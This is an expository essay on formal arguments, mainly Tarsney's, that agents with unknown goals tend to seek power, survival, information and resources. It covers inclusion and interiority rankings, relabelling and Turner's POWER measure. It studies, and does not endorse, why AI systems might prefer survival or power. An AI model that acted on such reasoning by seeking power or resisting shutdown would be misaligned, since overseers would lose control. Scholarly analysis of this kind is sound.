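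Exact ties matter less when the helpless agent faces a certain outcome. If outcome 1 of three is bound to happen, a third of all agents get their favourite without any power, even when ties have probability zero. If these agents are equally likely to choose either situation, a random agent chooses absolute power with probability 5/6.

### The plane in which the interior lies

These results depend on what "interior" means. A point is in the interior of a region if every point within some small distance of it also belongs to the region, so the definition must specify which nearby points count.

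- If all triples of numbers count, no available set has an interior. The probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, so the triangle is a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, and every lottery has neighbours just off the sheet. Interiority would never hold.
- If only lotteries count, points beyond the triangle's edges don't matter. Every lottery near a corner is then available to an agent with absolute power, so even the corners are interior. Absolute power would rank above itself, which contradicts Proposition 2, since no agent strictly prefers a situation to itself.
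- If all points in the plane of the triangle count, including those beyond its edges, the corners and edges are on the boundary and both propositions hold.

The third reading is needed here. An example in Tarsney's appendix seems to use another, where the midpoint between two sure outcomes counts as interior because points on the line between them surround it. On that reading, a single lottery is its own interior, so a powerless agent's situation would rank above itself.

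The plane reading also makes interiority sensitive to irrelevant detail. Suppose we split each of the three cities into two outcomes, according to whether a distant star explodes that night, which happens with probability 1/10 whatever the traveller does. Every available lottery then gives the three "explosion" outcomes a total probability of 1/10. The available set is therefore flat within the larger space of lotteries and has no interior, so even an agent that can pick any city does not rank above any other agent. An agent that cares only about the star gains nothing from a choice of cities. Inclusion still ranks the situations as before, because the smaller set still lies within the larger one.

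### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney argues that several goals often proposed as instrumentally convergent are special cases of these relations. The simplest is survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available. If it could have obtained that lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival ranks at least as high as destruction by inclusion, and higher if any of the surviving agent's actions would change the lottery. Survival usually ranks higher by interiority too, unless the lottery after the agent's death is on the boundary of the set it could obtain alive. The lottery is on that boundary if even one outcome in the model is impossible without the agent.

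The step about doing nothing is an idealization. If others react to the agent's mere presence, an agent that survives but does nothing may not be able to reproduce what would have happened in its absence. The argument also does not cover risks to survival, and an option that leaves more choices for later can make survival less likely. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a repeated choice between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death, after which a survivor faces the same choice again. If each plan for the whole game is equally likely to suit a randomly chosen agent best, the agent will probably play roulette, because only one plan starts with the safe option and many start with roulette. If we record only whether the agent lives or dies, inclusion does not rank the two options, because only the safe one guarantees survival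 and only roulette can bring death.

Information fits a ranking by inclusion better. According to Good's theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, a rational agent will make any free and relevant observation before it acts. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, notes that Hosiasson had anticipated the result in a neglected 1931 paper, as had Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note. "Free" is a strong condition. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, take it to mean that observing uses no money or time and forgoes no opportunities, and they require that observing not affect the events on which success depends.

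They illustrate the theorem with a bet on a horse, in which the bettor wins or loses a dollar. Suppose the horse wins with probability 1/2, and a tipster predicts a win half the time and is right 80% of the time, whether the tip is a win or a loss. Hearing the tip gives the bettor two more strategies, following it and doing the opposite.

| Strategy | Win a dollar | Lose a dollar | No change | Expected gain |
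|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet, whatever the tip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Do not bet, whatever the tip | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bet only if the tip is "win" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | $0.30 |
| Bet only if the tip is "lose" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −$0.30 |

The tip expands the available set from the line between the first two lotteries to a four-sided figure that contains this line. The line is still included because the agent can ignore the tip, in which case averaging over what it might hear gives back the original lottery. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that can set a different tax regime in each state. It can do at least as well as one limited to a single national regime, because it can choose the same regime everywhere.

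So a situation with free information never ranks lower by inclusion than the same situation without it, and it ranks higher if the information makes any new lottery available. It does not always rank higher by interiority. The bettor can keep its money for certain with or without the tip, so an agent that wants only to keep its money gains nothing from the tip.

Ahmed and Salow also offer a counterexample to Good's theorem. An unmarked clock has one hand, which is equally likely to point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows these to three neighbouring directions, with the true one in the middle. Two bets, on "odd" and "even", each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar. Before looking, the agent gives each a probability of 1/2 and buys neither. If the hand points to 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the agent buys "even" and loses. The same happens wherever the hand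 points, so the agent would do better not to look. The example requires that an agent can have evidence without knowing exactly what that evidence is. Philosophers dispute this, and Ahmed and Salow conclude only that Good's theorem is not the obvious truth it seems to be.

The counterexample does not show that looking shrinks the available set, because "look, then decline both bets" is still a strategy. However, the agent will not follow it, since the bet will seem worth buying after looking. Ulysses faced the same problem, and Tarsney's assumptions about future choices exclude it.

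Gallow gives another case, in which an agent that wants only paperclips gives some up to avoid information. A perfect predictor has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it will hand one back at the end, and none otherwise. The agent first decides whether to give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. Suppose it always chooses the act it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. If it knows the prediction, it won't hand one back, so the predictor will have given it nothing. If it doesn't know, it will hand one back and end up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9, so it chooses not to learn the prediction. Tarsney's trees exclude this case too, because the probabilities at their chance nodes don't depend on the agent's strategy.

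Resources such as money, energy and computing power are the hardest of the three cases. Tarsney says they can be examples of interiority if they make an agent more effective at any goal it might have, as in the move from the triangle of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to that of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). He grants that real resources fit this description only with considerable idealization. If an agent can already force some event, no resource can increase its power by interiority. Even inclusion requires that the agent lose none of its available lotteries in getting the resource. Gallow's example is an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Any time it spends acquiring resources delays the milk, so the early-delivery lottery is no longer available.

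### Trade-offs and recorded choices

Tarsney concedes that real options will rarely, if ever, stand in either relation, because almost every choice gives something up. He defends the relations as useful idealizations, like Good's theorem, which remains informative even though information is hardly ever free. Gallow points out that even a longer list of options can have drawbacks, since it takes more deliberation and may provoke resentment or competition. Once a model includes these drawbacks among the outcomes, a longer list of options need not mean a larger available set.

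A more serious difficulty arises if the outcomes record what the agent chose. Gallow calls a decision "small world" if some outcome could follow from more than one act, and "grand world" if none could. In one example, an agent can bring about any outcome with certainty, or take an uncertain act that might lead to any of them. In the small-world version, no agent strictly prefers the uncertain act to all the others. In the grand-world version, an agent might, because it could prefer not knowing what will happen. Gallow considers the grand-world description more realistic. An agent that most wants to calculate digits of π may not want to stop to seize resources, whatever it could do with them later.

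In a grand-world choice, two options have no lotteries in common, so neither inclusion nor interiority can rank them. Tarsney accepts that if agents can care about their own actions in themselves, no goal is absolutely convergent. But he suggests that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to think the agent is more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. If so, power could still be convergent in the weaker senses.

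A traveller can take either a sure trip to Amsterdam or a free choice between Amsterdam and Bangkok. If "Amsterdam, having kept the choice open" and "Amsterdam, having given it up" count as separate outcomes, there are three outcomes, and the free choice makes two of them available. Each of the three is equally likely to be a random agent's favourite. If exact ties have probability zero, the chance that the agent takes the free choice is therefore 2/3, down from 3/4 when the two Amsterdam outcomes count as one. The agent still tends to keep its options open, but explaining this requires a ranking that ignores which outcomes an agent controls.

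### Are the results true by definition?

Gallow objects that some claims about the value of power are true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, then power is useful, but so are free birthday candles and a free ability to dance the Macarena, and that doesn't show that superintelligent machines will seek them. Thorstad makes a related objection to a definition by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which equates power with how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals. He finds it unsurprising that agents would seek power in this sense, and notes that an agent could use it to benefit humanity or save the whales. The result does not show that agents would seek power over people.

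Tarsney replies that Gallow's definition depends on an agent's particular ends, whereas inclusion and interiority are defined without reference to ends. He admits that his propositions are elementary but argues that they matter because they imply that agents may make sacrifices or take risks to gain power, and because they cover more specific goals such as survival and information.

The reply answers the charge that the propositions are tautologies, because getting from the lotteries an agent can obtain to the preferences of every possible agent requires a theorem about convex sets. But ranking situations by inclusion can still count a candle as an increase in power. An agent with a free candle can ignore it, so every lottery it could obtain before is still available, and the set grows if the candle makes any new lottery possible.

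The formula 1/2 + s/2 gives very different probabilities in different cases. Suppose an agent can force any one of 49 outcomes, and a candle would add a fiftieth. If exact ties have probability zero, the new outcome is a random agent's favourite with probability 1/50, so the agent takes the candle with probability 0.51. Suppose instead that money would turn a single sure outcome into a free choice among all 50. The agent then takes the money with probability 0.99. Inclusion ranks having each item above not having it, but it doesn't show that the agent is much more likely to take the money than the candle. Interiority excludes the candle, but it also excludes the money, because the agent could already force an outcome without either.

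## Ranking situations without regard to which outcomes are controlled

Inclusion cannot compare a traveller who may choose between Amsterdam and Bangkok with one who can only go to Cardiff. Only the first has a choice, but an agent that likes Cardiff best would rather be the second. Tarsney points out that "power" in ordinary speech can mean the ability to bring about what one wants, and in that sense, which traveller has more power depends on what they want. A notion of power for agents with unknown goals cannot rely on what they want, so he proposes that it should ignore which outcomes an agent controls.

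He makes this precise by relabelling outcomes. A relabelling, or permutation, moves each outcome's probability to some outcome, and no two probabilities to the same one. For example, exchanging Amsterdam and Cardiff turns the lottery (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). To relabel a situation, we apply the same relabelling to every lottery in its available set. (Turner and colleagues use relabelling similarly to say what holds for "most" goals.) Tarsney then defines two more rankings.

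- *Permuted inclusion*: situation A ranks at least as high as situation B if A's set contains some relabelling of B's set, and higher if A's set also contains a lottery that the relabelled set lacks.
- *Permuted interiority*: A ranks higher than B if some relabelling of B's set lies in the interior of A's set.

The table compares pairs of situations with four outcomes. "Higher" means that the first situation ranks above the second.

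| First situation | Second situation | Inclusion | Permuted inclusion | Permuted interiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure choice between outcomes 1 and 2 | Outcome 3 happens regardless | unranked | higher | unranked |
| Sure choice between outcomes 1 and 2 | Sure choice between outcomes 3 and 4 | unranked | tie | unranked |
| Boost case | Equal raffle, no influence | higher | higher | higher |
| Sure choice between outcomes 1 and 2 | Exclusion case | unranked | unranked | unranked |
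| Exclusion case | Boost case | unranked | unranked | unranked |

Relabelling does not help with the last pair because the exclusion and boost cases already treat all four outcomes alike, so relabelling the outcomes leaves each set unchanged.

A and B cannot each rank above the other, even under different relabellings. If they did, A's set would strictly contain a relabelled copy of B's, which would strictly contain a relabelled copy of A's. Some relabelling would therefore turn A's set into a strictly smaller part of itself, and each repetition would make it smaller still. But a finite list of outcomes has only finitely many relabellings, so repeating any one of them eventually restores the original order, as swapping two outcomes does after two steps and rotating three does after three. Once the order was restored, A's set would be strictly contained in itself, which is impossible.

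### Relabelling and the random agent

Tarsney's Proposition 3 is that permuted inclusion is weakly but not strictly convergent. He argues for weak convergence by symmetry. If a random agent is equally likely to prefer B's set or its relabelled copy, then it is at least as likely to choose A as B, because A offers everything in the copy and perhaps more.

This works when the relabelling exchanges outcomes in pairs. If it exchanges Amsterdam and Cardiff, then for every agent that prefers the original set, there is an equally likely agent with the utilities of those two cities exchanged, and that agent prefers the copy. But a relabelling that rotates three outcomes doesn't match agents up in this way, and the claim is false for such relabellings. A counterexample uses three situations, each with a single available lottery.

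| Lottery | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Third | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Suppose each agent cares about only one city, chosen uniformly at random. Agents that want Bangkok or Cardiff prefer the second lottery to the first, so a random agent chooses the second with probability 2/3. For the same reason, it chooses the third over the second with probability 2/3, and the first over the third with probability 2/3. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, in which majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Regularity requires some agents to have other preferences, but if only a small share do, these probabilities barely change.

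The three lotteries are relabellings of one another, so permuted inclusion ties them. Weak convergence would then require each of these probabilities to be exactly 1/2. If agents are instead content with any city but one, the cycle reverses. So no ranking that ties every situation with all its relabellings can be weakly convergent.

The proposition becomes true if we allow only paired relabellings, in which each outcome either stays put or trades places with one other. But the resulting ranking is not transitive. Exchanging Amsterdam and Bangkok in the first lottery gives (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), and then exchanging Amsterdam and Cardiff gives the second lottery. The ranking ties the first lottery with the intermediate one and the intermediate one with the second, but it leaves the first and second unranked.

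Strict convergence fails even for paired relabellings. In Tarsney's counterexample, an agent can go up and get the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), or go down and choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones. The lower situation also offers a second lottery, so it ranks strictly higher.

All three lotteries give outcome 3 the same probability, so the agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers outcome 1 or outcome 2. If it prefers outcome 1, it goes up, because the upper lottery gives that outcome probability 1/2 and the lower ones give it at most 1/3. If it prefers outcome 2, it goes down. By symmetry, the two preferences are equally likely, so the agent goes down with probability 1/2. The extra lottery doesn't change this probability, because only agents that would go down anyway could benefit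 from it.

### Enlarging the set in every direction

Permuted interiority requires A's set to extend beyond the relabelled copy in every direction, so the extra lotteries are useful to every agent that prefers some outcomes to others. This relation is strictly but not absolutely convergent (Proposition 4).

For example, in one situation the agent can only get the lottery (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). In another, it can choose any lottery in the triangle with corners (0.88, 0.06, 0.06), (0.76, 0.18, 0.06) and (0.76, 0.06, 0.18). Outcome 1 then has probability at least 0.76, the others have at least 0.06 each, and the agent distributes the remaining 0.12 as it likes. Exchanging outcomes 1 and 3 turns the fixed lottery into (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which is in the interior of the triangle, at its centre, so the triangle ranks higher by permuted interiority.

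An agent that wants only outcome 3 still chooses the fixed lottery, which gives that outcome probability 0.8, while the triangle offers at most 0.18. Agents with similar tastes make the same choice, and by regularity the set of such agents has positive probability, so the relation is not absolutely convergent. Tarsney's own counterexample compares a sure choice between two of four outcomes with an even lottery over the other two, but it works only if a line of lotteries counts as having an interior.

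A random agent still tends to choose the triangle. By symmetry, half of all agents value outcome 1 above outcome 3, and these agents prefer the triangle's centre to the fixed lottery. They all choose the triangle, which contains the centre and better lotteries around it. Some agents that slightly prefer outcome 3 also choose the triangle, which raises the probability of choosing it above 1/2. For example, an agent with utilities 0.95, 0 and 1 for outcomes 1, 2 and 3 values the centre at 0.86 and the fixed lottery at 0.895, but it can get 0.902 from the triangle's third corner.

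The general proof shows that such agents always exist. If A's set contains B's, Proposition 1 applies. Otherwise B's set differs from its relabelled copy, and neither contains the other, because if one did, repeating the relabelling would again produce a set smaller than itself. So one utility function has a higher maximum expected utility in B's set, and another has a higher maximum in the copy. As we move gradually from the first utility function to the second, the maximum in each set changes continuously, so at some point the two are equal. With at least three outcomes, we can choose a path that avoids utility functions that value every outcome equally.

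At the point where B and the copy tie, A is strictly better than the copy, because the copy lies in A's interior, so A is also strictly better than B. A remains strictly better than B for nearby utility functions that favour B over the copy, and these have positive probability, as in the proof of Proposition 1.

This proof uses Proposition 3, so it also needs the restriction to paired relabellings. Suppose the agent with the first of the three city lotteries can also move 0.01 of probability from any city to any other. The interior of its set of available lotteries then contains a relabelling of the second lottery, so by Tarsney's definition the set ranks above the second lottery. But agents that want only Bangkok or only Cardiff still choose the second lottery, and together they can make up almost two thirds of the total.

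### Counting options

Rotations cause trouble because agents differ in how strongly they want things, but these differences do not matter when an agent can choose an outcome with certainty. An agent that can force any one of k outcomes gets its favourite among them, so only the order of its preferences matters. If exact ties have probability zero, symmetry makes every order equally likely.

Permuted inclusion ranks sure choices by their number of outcomes. We can relabel any two outcomes as any other two by swapping them in pairs, so all sure choices between two outcomes rank equally, and any sure choice among three ranks above them. If the agent must decide between a set of k outcomes and a set of m different ones, and exact ties between outcomes have probability zero, it picks the first set with probability k/(k + m).

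Economists had already reached this ranking by studying freedom of choice. They call the options open to a person an opportunity set, or menu, and ask how much freedom it gives. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that any transitive ranking of finite menus that meets three plausible conditions must rank them by their number of options. In *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2004), Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik state the conditions as follows.

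- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: any two menus with a single option tie.
- *Simple expansion monotonicity*: a menu with two options ranks above a menu with only one of them.
- *Strong independence*: adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they rank against each other.

A small case shows how the proof works. The menus {a} and {c} tie because neither offers a choice. Adding b to both shows that {a, b} ties with {b, c}. The menus {b} and {d} also tie, and adding c to both shows that {b, c} ties with {c, d}. By transitivity, {a, b} ties with {c, d}. Repeating these steps shows that larger menus of equal size also tie. For menus of different sizes, {a, b} ranks above {a}, so adding c to both puts {a, b, c} above {a, c}, and repeating this step extends the result to larger menus. The theorem does not assume that the ranking is complete, because completeness follows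 from the conditions.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the conditions one at a time to find out which of them matters most to the result. If adding a second option is required only not to reduce freedom, one other ranking becomes possible, in which all menus tie. If, in addition, independence applies only when options are added and not when they are removed, the ranking may also count options up to some cap and ignore the rest. With a cap of two, for example, a choice among a thousand outcomes would tie with a choice between two. All these rankings still depend only on the number of options, and Foster concludes that the key condition is the one that treats all single options alike. This condition has the same role as relabelling in Tarsney's definitions.

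Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, relate the number of options a person has to the outcome she can expect. They study procedures, such as votes or the assignment of goods, in which people do best by reporting their preferences honestly. A person's menu is the set of outcomes she can bring about by changing her report. If she is equally likely to have any strict ranking of the outcomes, a menu with more options gives her a better chance of getting an outcome near the top of her ranking, whatever cutoff is used for "near the top". For example, with four possible outcomes, a single option is her favourite with probability 1/4 and one of her top two with probability 1/2. With two options, her chances of getting such outcomes rise to 1/2 and 5/6.

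### Similar options and worthless ones

Critics object that counting options ignores how much they differ. Basteck and Lojkine recall that Pattanaik and Xu themselves gave the example of adding a red car to a transport menu that already includes a blue one. A count treats this as just as large a gain as adding a train. To address this, Basteck and Lojkine merge outcomes if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference she might have. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a separate measure of how similar the options are.

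The objection also applies to the random agent. Suppose it can have either a train or a free choice between the two cars, and exact ties have probability zero. It picks the cars with probability 2/3 if the model lists them as two outcomes, but only 1/2 if the model lists them as one outcome, "car". As with the two Amsterdam outcomes earlier, the probability depends on how finely the model divides outcomes.

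A second objection is that a count ignores how good the options are. Barberà and colleagues quote Amartya Sen's example of a person who would like to walk home from the office. Counting options implies that she has as much freedom when she may only hop home on one leg as when she may only walk, which Sen finds absurd. For similar reasons, he doubts that also being allowed to hop would increase her freedom if she may already walk.

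One might respond by counting only options that a reasonable person could want. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden, who anticipated many of Pattanaik and Xu's ideas by nearly a decade, showed that this response conflicts with the rule that all situations offering no choice tie. They call an option significant if some reasonable person in the agent's position would strictly prefer it to every other available option. Adding a significant option should increase freedom, and adding any other option should leave it unchanged. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Then {walk, hop} ranks above {hop}, because walking is significant. {hop} ties with {walk}, because neither offers a choice. {walk} ties with {walk, hop}, because hopping is not significant. So {walk, hop} ranks above itself, which is impossible.

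Foster avoids the contradiction by dropping the requirement that all no-choice situations rank equally. He starts from a list of preferences that the agent might have. A menu's score is the number of options, on the menu or not, that meet one condition: under each of these preferences, something on the menu is at least as good. If all the preferences rank walking above hopping, {walk} scores two and {hop} scores one. If every order of preference is possible, only the menu's own options count, so the measure reduces to Pattanaik and Xu's count. If only one order is possible, the measure ranks menus by their best option.

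Sen's objection is therefore stronger the more one knows about the agent. A forecaster who knows that an AI system's designers have made some outcomes unattractive to it should not give those outcomes the same weight as the others. A forecaster who knows nothing about its goals has no basis for treating any outcome as insignificant, but would still have to decide whether outcomes as similar as the red and blue cars should count separately.

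There is also no obvious way to extend counting to situations with chance, since most available sets contain infinitely many lotteries. Barberà and colleagues note that Pattanaik and Xu later studied infinite menus, for which one natural ranking is by volume. Volume does not change under relabelling, but it can be a poor predictor of which situation an agent would choose. The exclusion and boost sets each fill 1/27 of the tetrahedron of all lotteries. A sure choice among three of the four outcomes fills only one face, which has no volume. Yet an agent that cares about a single outcome, equally likely to be any of the four, prefers the sure choice to the boost case with probability 3/4.

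### Situations without chance

Neither interiority relation ranks any two deterministic situations, in which everything depends on the agent's choices. In such a situation, the agent can force at least one outcome, so no other situation can rank above it by interiority. Relabelling does not change this, because it only replaces one forced outcome with another. So neither relation ranks a free choice among a thousand outcomes above or below the certainty of one other outcome, even though a random agent takes the free choice with probability 1000/1001 if exact ties have probability zero.

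Plain interiority cannot avoid this gap, since no absolutely convergent ranking covers more pairs than it does. Permuted interiority guarantees only a probability above 1/2, and here a broader relation can close the gap. This relation ranks A above B if A's set strictly contains B's, or if A ranks above B by permuted interiority with paired relabellings only. Strict convergence is a condition on each ranked pair separately, and every pair in the broader relation meets it by Proposition 1 or the corrected Proposition 4, so the broader relation is also strictly convergent. It ranks a free choice between outcomes 1 and 2 above the certainty of outcome 1.

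Tarsney remarks that other strictly convergent relations rank more pairs than permuted interiority does, but does not construct one. We can extend permuted interiority by also ranking deterministic situations by their number of outcomes. Suppose one list of outcomes is longer than another and does not contain all of it. Swapping outcomes in pairs can turn the shorter list into a copy that fits inside the longer one with at least one outcome left over, so a random agent is at least as likely to choose the longer list as the shorter one. The probability of choosing the longer list is above 1/2 because some agents like the leftover outcome best and an outcome found only on the shorter list second best. These agents prefer the shorter list to its copy but still choose the longer list. Under the extended relation, the traveller with a choice between Amsterdam and Bangkok ranks above the one who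 can only go to Cardiff. If exact ties have probability zero, a random agent would rather be the first traveller with probability 2/3.

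## Averaging over goals, and why no complete ranking fits every agent

None of Tarsney's four rankings compares the excluder with the booster, but a numerical measure would have to. An obvious candidate is the average, over all possible agents, of how well each could do in a situation. This average requires a probability distribution over goals, and changing that distribution can reverse the ranking.

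### The definition of POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) defined the best-known measure of this kind, called POWER, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves step by step among a finite number of states, and each action fixes the probabilities of the next state. A goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number. The agent collects the reward of its current state at every step, and the process need not end. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now.

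For a state s,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward of the agent's current state, s, and V(s) is the greatest expected total of discounted reward from s onwards, including R(s). The average weights each reward function by its probability.

Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent gets this reward whatever it does next. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). This sum grows without limit as γ approaches 1. With γ at 0.99, an agent that can only collect a reward of 1/2 at every step has a future total of 49.5. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ divides the total by the sum of the weights, which gives a weighted average of future rewards, so that agent's POWER is 1/2 for every γ.

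The discount factor γ still matters when options are far away. Suppose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and an agent must take ten steps without a choice before it reaches a state where it can pick one of four permanent states. The state with the choice has POWER 0.8. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives a formula for such delays. By that formula, the agent's POWER at the start is 0.60 if γ is 0.9 and 0.77 if γ is 0.99.

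The discount factor γ also matters when an agent can visit a state but not stay there. Turner and colleagues compare three states under the same uniform rewards. In the first, the agent has been shut down and stays where it is, so its POWER is 1/2. In the second, the agent can stay put or move permanently to another state, and its POWER is 2/3. In the third, the agent can stay put or visit a neighbouring state, but it must return on the next step. It can collect a neighbour's higher reward only every other step, so its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

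### A single choice among permanent outcomes

The formula simplifies if the agent makes one choice and then stays in the resulting outcome forever. An outcome with utility u yields u at every later step, for a discounted total of uγ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves u, so POWER is the average, over utility functions, of the highest expected utility in the available set.

In a longer tree, the states along the way have rewards too, but their share of the total shrinks toward zero as γ approaches 1. The scores below use the simple formula, so they depend only on the available set.

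Inclusion compares the highest expected utilities in two situations for each agent separately, while POWER averages them across agents. A situation that ranks at least as high by inclusion therefore has at least as much POWER, whatever the distribution over goals. If the distribution is symmetric, relabelling outcomes doesn't change the average, so the same holds for permuted inclusion. The rotations that made random agents' choices among three city lotteries cyclic don't change the average either, so all three lotteries have the same POWER.

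### Scores with uniform utilities

If the utility of each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that can choose any of k outcomes with certainty gets the highest of k draws. All k draws are below x with probability x^k, so the highest averages k/(k + 1). The score is 1/2 for one outcome, 2/3 for two, 3/4 for three and 4/5 for four, so each further option adds less than the one before.

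For the exclusion and boost cases, it helps to start from the equal raffle, which gives an agent the average utility of the four outcomes. Each boost lottery lies a third of the way from the raffle to certainty of one outcome. The exclusion lotteries are equally far from the raffle but in the opposite directions. So

- the booster gets the average plus a third of the gap between the average and the best outcome;
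- the excluder gets the average plus a third of the gap between the worst outcome and the average.

Four uniform draws have an expected average of 0.5, an expected best of 0.8 and an expected worst of 0.2. The best and the worst are each 0.3 from the average, so both situations have a POWER of 0.6.

### The event average

Tarsney instead considers the highest probability the agent can give each event, averaged over all events, including the empty one. He describes the result as the agent's average power to bring about any given event.

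Averaging the highest achievable probability over all 16 events is the same calculation as before with a different population of agents. Each agent's utility for each of the four outcomes is set to 0 or 1 by a separate fair coin toss. Such an agent values every outcome in some event at 1 and every other outcome at 0, so its expected utility is the probability of that event. The highest probability it can give the event is therefore also the highest expected utility it can get.

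| Outcomes in the event | Number of events | Excluder's highest probability | Booster's highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The booster's probability is 1/6 higher for each of the four single outcomes, and the excluder's is 1/6 higher for each of the four events with three outcomes. Each agent's probabilities add up to 31/3 over the 16 events, so both averages are 31/48. An agent with a sure choice among k outcomes can force every event that contains at least one of them and has zero probability of achieving the rest, so its average over all events is 1 − 1/2^k.

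| Situation | POWER, uniform utilities | Event average |
|---|---|---|
| Sure choice among all four outcomes | 4/5 | 15/16 |
| Sure choice among three outcomes | 3/4 | 7/8 |
| Sure choice between two outcomes | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Exclusion case | 3/5 | 31/48 |
| Boost case | 3/5 | 31/48 |
| Outcome 1 happens regardless | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Equal raffle, no influence | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both measures give the same score to all agents without influence, so unlike the list of forced events, they don't count a predetermined result as power. An agent without influence faces a single lottery, and with any symmetric distribution that lottery is worth the average utility of one outcome, however it divides the probability.

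The two measures also agree that the excluder and the booster tie, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. In both populations, replacing every utility u with 1 − u swaps the best and worst outcomes and gives a utility function exactly as likely as the original. The expected gap above the average therefore equals the expected gap below it, and any distribution with this symmetry produces the tie.

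### Easy and hard to please

An agent does better as the excluder if the average outcome is closer to its best outcome than to its worst, and better as the booster if the reverse is true. Tarsney calls agents "easy to please" if they find most outcomes nearly as good as possible, and "hard to please" if they find most outcomes nearly as bad as possible. Easy-to-please agents want protection against the few bad outcomes, while hard-to-please agents want better odds of the few good ones.

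Small changes to the uniform distribution can break the tie. Squaring each uniform draw makes most utilities smaller and a typical agent harder to please, while using one minus the square makes most utilities larger.

| Utility of each outcome | Expected worst | Expected average | Expected best | Excluder's POWER | Booster's POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 1/5 | 1/2 | 4/5 | 27/45 | 27/45 |
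| Square of a uniform draw | 1/15 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 19/45 | 20/45 |
| One minus the square | 1/3 | 2/3 | 14/15 | 35/45 | 34/45 |

In each of the three rows, the utilities are independent, lie between 0 and 1, and have the same distribution for every outcome, so no row favours one outcome over another. The rows still give three different answers.

Turner proves that the POWER of a mixed population is the average of its groups' POWERs, weighted by each group's share. If a share θ of agents have squared utilities and the rest have utilities of one minus the square, the excluder's lead over the booster is (1 − 2θ)/45. The excluder therefore ranks higher when fewer than half the agents have squared utilities, which make them harder to please, and the booster ranks higher when more than half do.

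### Proposition 5

Tarsney's Proposition 5 implies that no complete ranking of situations is even weakly convergent, so replacing POWER or the event average with a better formula would not remove the disagreement. He proves it for three or more outcomes, using exclusion and boost cases. With four outcomes, the proof needs only two kinds of agent.

| Agent | As the excluder | As the booster |
|---|---|---|
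| One bad outcome, worth 0; the others worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One good outcome, worth 1; the others worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If the agent with one bad outcome is the booster, it cannot do better than to give its extra tickets to one of the good outcomes, which leaves the bad one with probability 1/6.

Suppose that 99% of agents have one bad outcome, equally likely to be any of the four, and the remaining 1% have independent uniform utilities. This distribution is symmetric, regular and almost surely non-uniform, as Tarsney requires. The 1% are included to make it regular. The 99% all prefer exclusion, and so do half of the 1%, by the mirror argument, so a random agent chooses exclusion with probability 0.995. If the 99% have one good outcome instead, a random agent chooses boosting with probability 0.995.

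If a complete ranking places exclusion at least as high as boosting, the second population is a counterexample to weak convergence, because a random agent there chooses exclusion with probability 0.005, while weak convergence requires at least 1/2. If the ranking places boosting at least as high as exclusion, the first population is a counterexample. If the two tie, both populations are counterexamples. Every numerical measure produces a complete ranking, so every numerical measure fails weak convergence in at least one of the two populations.

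No ranking can settle the comparison between exclusion and boosting, but a better partial ranking could settle some others that permuted inclusion leaves open. For example, permuted inclusion does not rank a sure choice between two outcomes against either exclusion or boosting. Yet in every permitted population, a random agent offered this pair of outcomes and either alternative is more likely to choose the pair. With probability at least 1/2, the pair contains an outcome the agent likes best, and nothing can be better than having that for certain. (An agent that likes three outcomes equally best is indifferent between the pair and exclusion, and picks each with probability 1/2.) Some agents choose the pair even when it lacks their favourite, because it contains a second choice that is nearly as good. With a symmetric and regular distribution, POWER also ranks the pair above both exclusion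 and boosting.

### Prevention and promotion

The excluder can mainly prevent outcomes, while the booster mainly has the power to promote them. To compare the two, suppose the booster can give its chosen outcome probability p, and the other three outcomes share the rest equally. The table shows the value of p at which the two situations have the same POWER.

| Population | Probability p that matches the excluder |
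|---|---|
| One good outcome | 0.33 |
| Squared uniform utilities | 0.45 |
| Uniform utilities | 0.50 |
| One minus the square | 0.56 |
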